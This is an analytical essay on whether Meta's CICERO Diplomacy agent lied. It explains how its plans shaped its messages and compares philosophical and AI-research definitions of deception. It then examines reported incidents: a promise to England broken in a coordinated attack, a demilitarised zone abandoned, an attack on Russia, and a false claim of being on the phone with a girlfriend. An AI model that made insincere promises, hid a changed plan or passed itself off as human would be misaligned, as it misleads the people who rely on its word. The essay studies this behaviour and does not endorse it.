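# Whether CICERO Lied: Definitions of Deception and the Diplomacy Evidence

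## How CICERO chose its words, and why its makers called it honest

CICERO is an artificial intelligence system that researchers at Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy against people. It was the first AI system to play the full game, including its conversations, at human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2022, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, and described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In 2023, Park, Goldstein and colleagues used its game records to argue in *AI Deception* that it was "an expert liar".

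People usually judge whether a speaker lied by comparing what the speaker said with what the speaker believed or planned. We have to guess at a person's plan, but CICERO's was an explicit list of moves, computed by a program and passed to the part of the system that wrote the messages. Whether CICERO lied therefore depends a good deal on how these two parts worked together.

### The game and the 2022 trial

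In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the European powers of 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. Whoever holds 18 wins outright. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. When two sides meet with equal support, nobody moves, so a player without help makes little progress. Before most turns, players therefore talk privately in pairs and promise each other support, truces or joint attacks. These promises are not binding, and because all players submit their orders in secret at the same time, they learn who kept their word only from the results. Players call an attack on an ally a "stab". The dispute about CICERO is largely about a distinction that Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) make in the rules summary in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level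 play in the game of Diplomacy*, where they warn that other players may be dishonest "or that they may simply change their plans".

Meta's team entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It played against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The site told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the team did not tell players that a particular game included an AI until the trial was over.

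### From plan to message

A diagram in the *Science* paper shows CICERO playing Austria. It has asked Italy to support an Austrian move into Bohemia, and Italy wants support into Bulgaria in return. CICERO agrees and adds that it has ordered its unit in Serbia to help.

Before that reply came a round of planning. The program drew up 35 plausible sets of orders for each player and predicted what the others would do, on the assumption that people want a good score but also behave much as human players usually do after such a conversation. In symbols, it modelled each player i as maximising

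U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, which gives a probability for each possible set of orders, and π_−i is everyone else's policies. The term u_i is the expected score, which a value function estimates. The policy τ_i is what a model of human play predicts from the board and the dialogue so far. D_KL measures how far π_i diverges from τ_i, and λ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

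CICERO then chose its own orders a by maximising u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ at 0.003. Because τ depends on earlier messages, promising a move tends to make that move more probable under τ and earns it a small bonus. If the promise makes the move ten times as probable as some alternative, the bonus is 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, on a scale where the average player's expected score is 0.143. CICERO would still choose the alternative if its u were higher by more than that. Brown and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for consistency with the dialogue when several actions have similar predicted values. The planner also didn't count the longer-run harm of breaking a promise, since Bakhtin and colleagues state that CICERO did not model how its dialogue might affect relationships over the course of a game.

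The team used the planner's result to form an "intent", a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it was writing to. This technical term implies nothing about whether CICERO had a mind. The parts of an intent differed considerably in quality.

- CICERO's own moves for the current turn were the single set of orders that it would have submitted if the turn had ended then. The planner output only one, so as to avoid a gap between talk and behaviour.
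- For the partner's moves, the program first kept the options that were plausible, with at least a tenth of the probability of the likeliest option under both the planner's prediction and a model of human intents. From those it took the one with the highest expected score for CICERO.
- Moves for later turns, up to the next movement turn, came from the model of human intents, with no planning behind them. The team judged that the future was too uncertain to justify the computing time.

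CICERO's statements about its orders for the current turn were therefore based on a real plan, while its promises about the next turn were based on a guess at what a human player in its position would intend.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then wrote the message, using the intent, the board, recent orders and CICERO's conversations with all six other players. The intent visibly affected the wording. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues show, CICERO, playing England, asks France to support a landing in Belgium when the intent sends an English army there, but offers France support into Belgium when the intent sends the army to Norway. But an intent covered only two players. The team considered adding third parties' moves and decided against it, partly because such intents are harder to label in human messages. CICERO's statements about a third player's plans were therefore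 much less tightly controlled than its statements about its own.

Several filters checked each draft message before CICERO sent it. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and others caught insults and repetition. Two of the filters matter for honesty.

The first check compared each message with CICERO's plan. A model estimated how probable CICERO's intended orders looked before and after the message, and the program dropped the message if it made them clearly less probable. This caught a flat denial of a planned attack but not silence about it, since an omission need not change the estimate. The check also covered only CICERO's own moves for the current turn.

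The other filter scored messages by their predicted consequences. The program sampled eight candidates, predicted how the recipient would act after reading each one, and calculated how well CICERO's intended orders would do against that reaction. If the best and worst scores differed by more than a set threshold, which the team calibrated to happen about 15% of the time, the program discarded the bottom three candidates and chose at random from the rest. This was meant to stop CICERO from warning its victims. Brown and colleagues compare the situation to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where nobody should announce Rock. The score did not measure truth, so a misleading message could do well if the recipient's likely reaction suited CICERO, and only the other filters could then block it.

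CICERO recomputed its intents after every message it sent or received, and at the end of the turn it submitted the orders in the latest one. So it could promise Italy support in the second minute, hear from Russia in the fourth, and order something else in the fifth, even though the promise matched its plan when it was written. Nothing in the published design required CICERO to tell Italy that the plan had changed. A separate model decided when to write and to whom, using the board and the conversation but not the intent. The team added a few rules, one of which made CICERO try to open a conversation with a player if its first intent of the turn involved cooperating with that player.

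### How the team labelled human messages

Diplomacy players lie, so a language model trained on their messages may write false sentences even when it is given a true plan. The team dealt with this when it prepared the training data.

To learn how plans relate to words, the model needed human messages paired with plans, but the game records contain only the messages and the final orders. The obvious approach would be to pair each message with the orders its sender submitted. But if a player assured France that Belgium was safe and then marched into Belgium, that pair would teach the model to associate a plan to take Belgium with a reassurance about Belgium. When the system itself planned to take Belgium, it would then reassure France, as the human did.

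Bakhtin and colleagues instead paired each message with the moves it implied. They trained another model, the intent model, to predict players' orders from their conversation. To label a message, they gave this model the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. They also appended two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders discussed. The intent model therefore predicts what the players would do if the message were sincere and the conversation ended there. The false reassurance about Belgium gets a label in which nobody attacks Belgium, so the lie enters the training data as an honest statement of a different plan. When a model trained on such pairs is given a true intent, it should write what a sincere person with that plan would write.

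The intent model needed examples in which words and orders agreed, so the team used what it called a "truthful" subset. Because nobody had recorded which players lied, the team had a dialogue model estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the following turn. The team used this estimate as a lie score and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. On a small test set that the researchers labelled by hand, the finished labelling method matched the content of messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler baseline.

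The truthful subset trained the model that did the labelling, though accounts of CICERO often get this step wrong. Park and colleagues write that its creators trained CICERO itself on that subset, and some forum users claim that its language model imitated only truthful people. Brown and colleagues set aside 20,563 of the 12,901,662 messages for validation and trained the dialogue model on all the rest, including lies. If the dialogue model had seen only honest messages, it would have had few deceptive phrasings to reproduce. It had seen plenty, but a correct intent at the time of writing and correct labels in training kept it from using them.

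The arrangement was probably weakest when honesty would have hurt CICERO's position most. Players seldom tell a neighbour that they are about to attack them, so few labels contain an attack on the person addressed. When CICERO planned one, the language model received an intent unlike most in its training data. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer the filters as a way to reduce it.

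### How often the words missed the plan

Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, judged messages that the model wrote in 126 game situations, without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They found 92.86% of CICERO's messages (117 of 126) consistent with its plan. For a version that saw the board but had no intents, the figure was 83.33% (105 of 126). The intents helped, but a message can also pass this test when the model doesn't know the plan, for instance because the message is vague. The experts had picked the situations for being interesting, and they judged the messages before any filtering.

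The evidence on the contradiction filter is thinner. The team calibrated it on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO played against people. Annotators marked just 20 of these as contradicting the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%), but it also removed 24% of the messages that had nothing wrong with them. In the league games, it removed almost 19% of what the language model generated.

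About 7% of drafts in the expert test and 2% in the early games contradicted CICERO's plan. If the filter performed as it did in calibration, between 1% and 3.5% of the messages sent in the trial would still have contradicted the plan behind them, or roughly 50 to 180 of 5,277 messages. The samples are small and the true number could fall outside this range, but it is unlikely to be zero, and the paper acknowledges that CICERO occasionally "contradicted its plans". Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating software at the University of Southern California, said of the published error rates, "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap" (USC ICT, *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, 2022).

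### What the makers claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues use the phrase "largely honest and helpful" in the discussion at the end of the *Science* paper, and credit this behavior to the strategic reasoning module's control over the dialogue. Elsewhere they write that conditioning messages on the action CICERO intends to play "maximizes Cicero's honesty". In this sense, a message is honest if it matches CICERO's plan when CICERO writes it.

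In a less guarded statement, Mike Lewis, one of the lead researchers, posted that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind...", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Park and colleagues omit "designed to" when they quote the post, which makes a statement about the design read like a guarantee of behaviour.

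The team answered questions on Reddit on 8 December 2022 through an account named MetaAI_Official. One member wrote that CICERO does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on the project, added that it only ever "lied" by accident. He said one could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and "genuinely" changed its plan later. His remark is some evidence, because he had seen the system's workings and outsiders reading transcripts had not. But the team's own error rates do not fully support it, since they imply that some messages did not match the plan even when CICERO sent them.

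Goff also told the magazine Vice that CICERO performed better when it did not lie, even when it told a player outright that it was attacking. Goff said it had learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. A player like this is discreet but could still mislead by omission. A later essay on the forum LessWrong, *We need to talk about Cicero*, criticizes the standard itself. It argues that consistency between message and plan that lasts only until the next message is "so localised that it hardly deserved the name".

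When the criticism reached the press in May 2024, Meta "did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions", according to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024). The company called CICERO "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. Not contesting the claim is different from conceding it, and the remarks that AFP quotes do not mention intents or changes of plan.

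Park and colleagues first released their paper in August 2023, accusing CICERO of premeditated deception, broken deals and bald-faced lies. The journal *Patterns* published a version in May 2024.

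## Definitions of lying and deception, with and without intention

Meta's team judged CICERO's honesty by its plans, while Park and colleagues looked at what its messages led other players to believe. Philosophers debated both kinds of standard long before CICERO, and their definitions differ on points that matter in Diplomacy, such as whether a false promise is a lie when the rules allow it.

### What a lie requires

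No definition of lying has universal acceptance. According to James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted one is that you lie if you tell another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Mahon splits this traditional definition into four conditions:

- The speaker makes a statement. Keeping quiet is not lying, unless the parties have agreed beforehand that silence counts as an answer.
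- The speaker believes the statement to be false, though it may turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied.
- The speaker addresses the person who is supposed to believe it. A gangster who says something false on the phone to mislead the FBI agents listening in has not lied to the agents.
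- The speaker intends the addressee to believe the statement. The lie doesn't have to succeed.

People can mislead each other without meeting the second condition. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, an attempt to deceive that is not a lie.

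Diplomacy players mostly talk about what they will do next, so whether they are lying usually depends on what they believe about their own coming moves. A player who promises support while planning to withhold it is making an insincere promise, which is a lie. If the player means the promise but drops it two minutes later, they have broken a commitment but not lied, because the definition concerns only the moment of speaking. Both judgments assume that the speaker has beliefs and intentions, and it is unclear whether CICERO had any.

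### Lies that fool nobody

The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated on an exam and denies it to the dean. The student knows that the dean is aware of the cheating but never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. The student doesn't intend to fool the dean, so on the traditional definition the denial isn't a lie.

Many people would call a false statement a lie even if everyone involved knew it was false. *What is Lying?* (Fallis, 2009) cites an experiment in which psychologists at the University of Oregon wrote short stories where everyone involved knew that the main character was not telling the truth. The psychologists intended these as examples of pretending, but both children and adults classed many of them as lies.

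Cases like the student's led Roy Sorensen to drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. In a 2007 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sorensen writes that "lying is just asserting what one does not believe". This is also broader than the traditional definition because someone who has no view on whether a statement is true can lie by asserting it. The definition's weak point is what counts as asserting. Sorensen says that an assertion must be something a person with no other information might believe, but Fallis objects that this doesn't clearly rule out an actor's lines in a play.

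Sorensen's broader definition doesn't make machines any easier to judge, because it only makes sense for a speaker that can believe what it says. If CICERO had no beliefs, then it believed none of its assertions, and all of them were lies on a literal reading of the definition, including the true ones.

### What deceiving adds

Deception has to produce a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Deception can also be done without words, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a journey in order to catch a thief.

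In a 2010 book, Carson defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, or to go on holding one, while knowing or believing that it is false. Carson also offers a looser version, which requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. For example, suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael has deceived her only under the looser version.

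Many philosophers say "mislead" rather than "deceive" when someone causes a false belief by accident. However, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977, before AI researchers took up the idea, that deception can be unintentional. They also counted letting someone keep a false belief as deception.

Omissions are harder to classify. Carson holds that withholding information can be deception when the other person clearly expects to receive it, as when a tax adviser fails to mention an exemption that would save the client money. Mahon, reviewing Carson's *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that the client's expectation is enough to show that the adviser intended to deceive. The same doubt applies when a Diplomacy player changes plans without telling an ally, as CICERO's design allowed it to do.

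### Lying in a game that allows it

Some philosophers think that a false statement is not a lie in a setting where everyone expects false statements. Carson's definition of lying requires the speaker to "warrant" the statement, which means to promise or guarantee, at least implicitly, that it is true. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), Carson imagines selling a house and telling a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price, when he would accept $80,000. Carson argues that this is typically not a lie, because negotiators don't warrant such statements. The clearest case is two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their positions and know that the other does too.

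In a note, Carson says the same about false statements of one's intentions in Risk, another board game of conquest. Carson admits that most people have no strong intuition about this case and says it should not be used to test definitions. So the conclusion about Risk follows from Carson's definition but is not independent evidence for it.

The psychologist Paul Ekman holds that a poker bluff is not a lie because players have notice from the rules that deception will occur. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has agreed to hear untruths. People who play Diplomacy have arguably agreed to hear them.

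Fallis disagrees about games. Under the 2009 definition, you lie if you say something you believe to be false while believing that a norm against doing so is in force. An actor on stage is not lying, because the norm does not apply to a performance. Detectives who invent fingerprint evidence to get a confession are lying, even if they have a good excuse, and the suspect can reasonably complain. On the television show *Liar's Club*, celebrities gave bizarre explanations of an unusual object and contestants guessed who was telling the truth. Fallis thinks that the celebrities lied to the contestants, but with permission, and that poker players have the same permission to bluff.

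Critics found that this definition counted some statements as lies that clearly were not. Fallis, in *Lying as a Violation of Grice's First Maxim of Quality* (2012), revised it to require that the speaker intend to communicate something false. The revised definition still doesn't require the speaker to intend that anyone believe the falsehood.

Diplomacy looks more like Fallis's game show than like Carson's two negotiators. Its players complain about lies, and Meta's team relied on these complaints when it picked out suspect turns. Players also risk armies on each other's promises, and talking would be pointless if nobody ever vouched for anything. A false promise in Diplomacy is therefore best described as a lie that the rules permit, and that permission affects how much we should blame the liar. Carson doesn't call such statements lies, but he reaches a similar moral conclusion, that misstating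 your bargaining position is usually acceptable if you have good reason to think the other side is doing it too.

The permission probably doesn't cover everything a player might say. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* cites work by Gregory Dees and Peter Crampton, who found that people generally condone false statements about the price a negotiator would accept, but not about facts such as the condition of the goods. The equivalent line in Diplomacy would separate claims about plans on the board from claims about the world outside the game.

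### Deception as a pattern of effects

Park and colleagues define an AI system as deceptive if it systematically causes people to form false beliefs, and does so in pursuit of something other than truth, such as winning a game. This definition does not depend on the speaker's mental states.

Park and colleagues give two reasons for their definition. First, it lets researchers study deception without settling the controversy over whether AI systems have beliefs, desires or even goals. Second, they care mainly about risk, and false beliefs can do damage whether or not the system that causes them has a mind. They therefore ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive in a human.

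In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that today's systems may well have beliefs and goals. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, not by what the system is made of. One argument for functionalism is that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their brains differ greatly. On one popular version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. We attribute beliefs and desires to people because these explain what people do, and Park and colleagues think beliefs and desires also help explain what AI systems write.

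Park and colleagues acknowledge that other theories have stricter requirements. Jerry Fodor, for example, required inner states that have content we can evaluate, cause behaviour, and mostly fit our everyday generalizations about belief and desire. CICERO's intents arguably meet the first two requirements, since we can check them against its orders and they influenced its messages. But engineers built the intents into the system, and Park and colleagues note that it may be important to distinguish representations used in designing a system from those that scientists posit to explain its behaviour.

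Some critics think language models only play roles, or only predict words without understanding them. Park and colleagues reply that a model can still adopt a deceptive role or make deceptive predictions, and that people will end up with false beliefs either way. Their reply is a good reason to study the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the system intended anything.

The word "systematic" excludes chance errors, so a chatbot that gets one date wrong has not deceived anybody. It also requires a pattern, so a single message can't count as deception by itself.

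The definition excludes a single honest error that happens to benefit the system, but it is less clear whether it excludes repeated ones. That depends on which of Park and colleagues' phrasings we use. Sometimes they say that the false beliefs must be a means to the outcome, which suggests that the beliefs must help bring it about. In the appendix they say only that the beliefs are "systematically related" to an outcome involved in the system's training or functioning.

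Their examples favour the looser reading. They count it as deception when language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model gains nothing from a reader's false belief about arthritis; it is imitating text that contained the mistake. If that is deception, then a Diplomacy program also deceives when its promises match its plans at the time it makes them, but it often changes those plans and wins partly because its allies relied on what it had said.

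This definition isn't enough to support the charge of premeditated deception. Park and colleagues describe that deception as a commitment that CICERO "never intended to keep". This is a claim about intention, which a pattern of false beliefs can't establish.

A newer definition deals with lucky errors directly. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, borrow from research on animal signals. They call a signal deceptive under three conditions:

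- The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit.
- That action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's own belief.

This definition counts an error as deception if the error becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender increases, recurs in similar contexts, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. A made-up reference that happens to please a user does not qualify. These criteria are clearer than the word "systematic". However, the definition is presented as free of assumptions about minds, yet its third condition still refers to what the sender believes.

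### Intention without a mind

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep the requirement of intention but define it by behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of who decides what, what each player can observe and what each stands to gain, with probabilities attached. Within such a game, they define two ordinary words as follows:

- **Belief:** an agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false.
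- **Intention:** an agent intends to influence something if that was its reason for acting. If the effect had already been secure, it would have chosen differently.

A signaller S then deceives a target T about a proposition if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

Their main example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S can see which. S either defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for making the move that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. The payoffs for a weak S are:

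| Weak S's move | T attacks | T does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues study, S always defends, whether it is strong or weak, and T attacks only if S retreats. T therefore learns nothing from seeing a defence. The probability that S is strong remains 0.9, so T expects a payoff of 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking.

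A weak S gets 2 by defending. If S retreated, T would attack and S would get 1. But if S were sure that T would never attack, S would retreat and get 3. S defends only to prevent the attack, so it intends T's decision not to attack and meets the first condition.

T acts as it would if it knew that S was strong, and would attack if it knew that S was weak. By the behavioural test, T believes that S is strong. This belief is false when S is weak, which satisfies the second condition. S meets the third because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is strong, since it defends either way. A weak S therefore deceives T without making any statement.

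The third step shows that this "belief" is far from the ordinary kind. A strong S also defends regardless of its type, so by the same test it doesn't believe that it is strong, even though it can see that it is. This doesn't affect the verdict here, because T isn't mistaken about a strong S. But under this test, a speaker who ignores whether something is true counts as not believing it.

Ward and colleagues use two more cases to show what their definition excludes. In the first, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time sincerely but wrongly calls a ball in. The player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire shares it, so the third condition isn't met. In the second, a submarine truthfully reports the location of a minefield to another submarine, and noise garbles the message. Ward and colleagues say this isn't deception because the sender didn't intend to cause the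 false belief.

However, their first condition mentions only the target's decision, not its belief. The submarine case seems to fail that condition only because they add that an agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it influences, and steering by a wrong map is not the best outcome. But if the garbled message happens to send the second submarine along a safe route anyway, the sender wanted that submarine to take a safe route, and the submarine has a false belief about the mines that the sender doesn't share. Taken literally, the three conditions then make an honest sender a deceiver, so this definition also has trouble with honest errors that turn out well.

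Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that, in practice, behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. In the war game we know every payoff, so we can work out what S would have done if it had been safe from attack. But a game transcript doesn't record what a player would have done in a different situation.

### Three kinds of definition

Some of these definitions require both an intention and a mind, some require no intention, and Ward and colleagues' definition requires an intention but no mind. Each of the three kinds calls for different evidence about CICERO.

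The traditional definition of lying and Carson's definition of deceiving both require a mental intention. Sorensen and Fallis drop the intention to deceive, but they still require a speaker with beliefs. To apply any of these definitions to CICERO, we have to argue that it had the required intentions or beliefs, or accept its computed plan as a substitute for them.

To decide whether CICERO had functional intention, we need to know whether it would have written a different message if its partner had been going to make the same move whatever the message said. The best test would be to rerun the system with the partner's move fixed. The obvious part to examine is the filter that scored draft messages by their predicted consequences.

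Applying Park and colleagues' definition to CICERO requires counting how often its messages left players with false beliefs, across many games rather than in a few striking transcripts, and checking whether those beliefs helped it.

CICERO's "intent" can tell us whether a message matched the plan, but not whether CICERO sent the message in order to mislead.

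## What the disputed messages show: lies, changed plans and broken promises

Suppose that France promises to protect an English fleet and then leaves it undefended. Anyone who compares the messages with the orders can see a broken commitment, but there are several possible explanations:

- France never planned to protect the fleet. The promise was insincere, and therefore a lie.
- France planned to protect the fleet, changed its plan, and told England or had no time to.
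- France planned to protect the fleet, changed its plan, and kept quiet while England went on relying on the promise. The promise was sincere, but France then concealed the change.

An insincere promise and a concealed change of plan can produce identical messages and orders, so comparing messages with orders, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) did for CICERO's games against people, can't show which one occurred. Park and colleagues separate the two faults. They write that an honest commitment must be honest when the speaker makes it and that the speaker must then uphold it, and they accuse CICERO of failing both requirements.

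### The North Sea

The most serious charge concerns game 438141, which CICERO won as France with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. CICERO asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and the two agreed to attack there. It then offered to defend England if another power moved there. When England seemed reassured, CICERO told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England was counting on French support.

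Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. Their argument runs as follows:

1. CICERO planned the attack with Germany before it promised England anything.
2. A player who already plans to betray someone does not mean a promise to protect them.
3. So CICERO never meant to keep its promise, and a change of mind can't explain why it broke it.

In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Park, Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the makers' claims about honesty "are false".

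This argument depends on CICERO still having the plot with Germany in mind when it wrote to England a minute later. It would be convincing about a person, who presumably would still have the plot in mind, but CICERO recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received, so its plan might have changed by then. The order of the messages in the transcript therefore doesn't establish what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England.

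At least three different histories inside CICERO could have produced these messages.

CICERO may have planned to attack England throughout, while its language model wrote a promise that contradicted that plan. The language model was trained on few hostile intents, and the filter meant to catch such contradictions missed about a third of the examples in its calibration set. The trial probably contained dozens of messages that contradicted CICERO's plans, so a search for deception like the one Park and colleagues made should find a few that look damning.

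**CICERO may have changed its plan twice.** It could have planned to attack when it wrote to Germany, to support England when it wrote to England, and to attack again by the time it returned to Germany. Meta said at launch that CICERO "develops and revises" its plans over time. The supplementary materials by Bakhtin and colleagues describe two features that make two changes in a five-minute turn more plausible.

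Before planning a message, CICERO always added an option that a human might discuss at that point in that conversation. When it talked to England and Germany, for example, it added an option suited to each conversation. If two options had nearly the same value, its choice could therefore depend on whom it was talking to.

CICERO also ran on several machines. To keep up with the fast games, the team gave each conversation its own machine and used one more to update the orders. The conversation machines "operated wholly independently". Because planning involved random sampling, the machine talking to England could have planned to support England while the machine talking to Germany planned to attack. CICERO would then have had two plans at once, without any change of plan. The machine talking to England could also have lacked the latest news from Germany, but only for seconds, since writing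 a message took 10 to 30 seconds.

It is hard to say how easily CICERO's plans changed. On average, it supported other players' units 6.9 times per game, compared with 5.8 times in the orders it would have given before any talking. Conversation clearly affected its orders, but these averages don't show how many plans changed and then changed back. In another test, Russia falsely thanked England for agreeing to land an army in Belgium. A model that only imitated human players had given a landing in Norway a probability of about 94%, but after the message it gave Belgium 85%. Bakhtin and colleagues say that CICERO's planning eliminated this weakness, which is some evidence that its plans changed less easily than this history requires.

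No plan covered CICERO's promise to defend England if someone invaded. An intent is a list of orders, so it can't express a condition. It also left out third parties, as Bakhtin and colleagues explain in the main paper, so the intent behind a message to England did not include a German attack. If the promise was about the next turn, the relevant part of the intent came from a model that imitated human players. CICERO may have offered protection simply because a friendly human France would have done so.

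### Applying Ward's conditions

Ward and colleagues' three conditions concern what CICERO intended, whether England came to hold a false belief, and whether CICERO shared that belief. England presumably did come to hold one, although Park and colleagues describe the messages but not the orders that followed.

 

Intention is harder to judge. On this definition, CICERO intended to influence England's moves if it would have acted differently had those moves been certain whatever it said. We can estimate this from the filter that scored drafts by their likely consequences. Suppose that one of the eight drafts reassured England and had the best score, and that all eight passed the other checks. Without the filter, CICERO would have had a 12.5% chance of sending that draft. With the filter, the program dropped the worst three and chose at random from the other five, which raises the chance to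 20%. If England's moves had been certain, all eight drafts would have scored the same and the chance would have stayed at 12.5%.

So when the filter acted, about 15% of the time, CICERO had a weak functional intention to influence England. If it was planning to attack, the filter favoured false reassurance, because an unsuspecting England is easier to attack. If it was planning to support England, the filter favoured messages that helped the two coordinate.

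Assuming that the filter did act, the three histories compare as follows:

| What happened inside CICERO | Did it intend to influence England? | Did it believe its promise? | Was the promise deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message contradicted a plan to attack | Weakly | No | Yes |
| The plan had switched to supporting England | Weakly | Yes | No |
| No plan covered the promise | Weakly | No, because nothing it did depended on the promise being true | Yes, if we apply the definition literally |

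Whether CICERO lied therefore depends on whether it "believed" its promise when it sent it. If the filter did not act, little evidence of intention remains, and even a promise that contradicted the plan may have been only a language model's mistake.

CICERO's last message to Germany doesn't prove that its promise to England was a lie, although it reads like a confession. The language model had access to all of CICERO's conversations, so it could report what England believed whether or not the promise had been sincere. The message is better evidence of concealment. CICERO described England's false belief to Germany, which was about to exploit it, and nothing in Park and colleagues' account suggests that CICERO ever corrected that belief. Chisholm and Feehan count letting someone keep a false belief as deception, so they could call this deceptive even if the promise was sincere.

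### The missing records

To decide between these histories, we would need to know CICERO's intent when it sent each message. Human Diplomacy players provided similar information for *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020) by labelling each message as truthful or not when they sent it. A log of CICERO's intents would serve the same purpose without relying on players to label their own messages honestly.

Meta released data files and visualisations of CICERO's games. According to the guide to the code, *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, these include conversations only with players who agreed to their release. Bakhtin and colleagues published the data behind their figures and tables in a separate archive. Neither the guide nor the archive's description mentions a log of intents.

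The code and trained models are available too, so researchers could reconstruct the position just before the promise to England and run the planner a hundred times. If CICERO planned to attack in nearly every run, the promise probably contradicted its plan. If the runs were split between attacking and supporting England, it would be more plausible that CICERO changed its plan later. The reconstruction would be less reliable if any of that game's conversations were missing, because the planner used all of them.

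### The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues present this as a betrayal, not as premeditated deception. Here the promise came before the hostile proposal, so an ordinary change of plan could explain the reversal.

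The agreement may also have been a weaker commitment for CICERO than it would be for a person. Demilitarised zones normally last for several turns, but CICERO's intents extended only to the next movement turn. Offering such a zone is also a standard courtesy in Diplomacy. To improve CICERO's opening messages, the team showed the language model examples by expert players, and in one of these Austria offers Germany a demilitarised zone in Tyrolia and Bohemia. CICERO could have learned the courtesy without any plan to keep the zone empty for long. England still had reason to rely on the agreement, and Park and colleagues don't report any warning from CICERO that its plans had changed.

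In another game, CICERO played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement by ordering an attack on Russia. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria.

Park and colleagues describe this reply as CICERO explaining its deception. If the explanation was accurate, it supports the makers, because a player who comes to fear an attack and strikes first has changed plans for an ordinary reason. But we can't rely on the explanation. Although the planner predicted Russia's moves and so may have expected an attack, the language model received only the planned orders, not the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that their model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions. CICERO's answer may have been only what a human playing Austria would plausibly say,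 so it is weak evidence of whether CICERO meant the agreement when it made it.

### The phone call

CICERO once went offline for ten minutes because of a fault in its infrastructure. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the lead researchers, made the exchange public in 2022.

The statement was plainly false, and no change of plan could excuse it. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped CICERO by leading the player to see it as human and trust it more. There is some evidence that seeming human was useful, since several players in the Meta team's earlier experiments without dialogue said they had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. The team also chose not to tell players which games included CICERO, partly to see how well it could pass as human.

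However, even if a statement benefited CICERO, that doesn't show CICERO made it for that reason. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, other games and problems with the website, because human players often discussed these things in the training data. To reduce this, the team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". The filter removed 10 drafts in a sample of 1,330. The excuse about a girlfriend looks like an invention of this kind that the filter missed.

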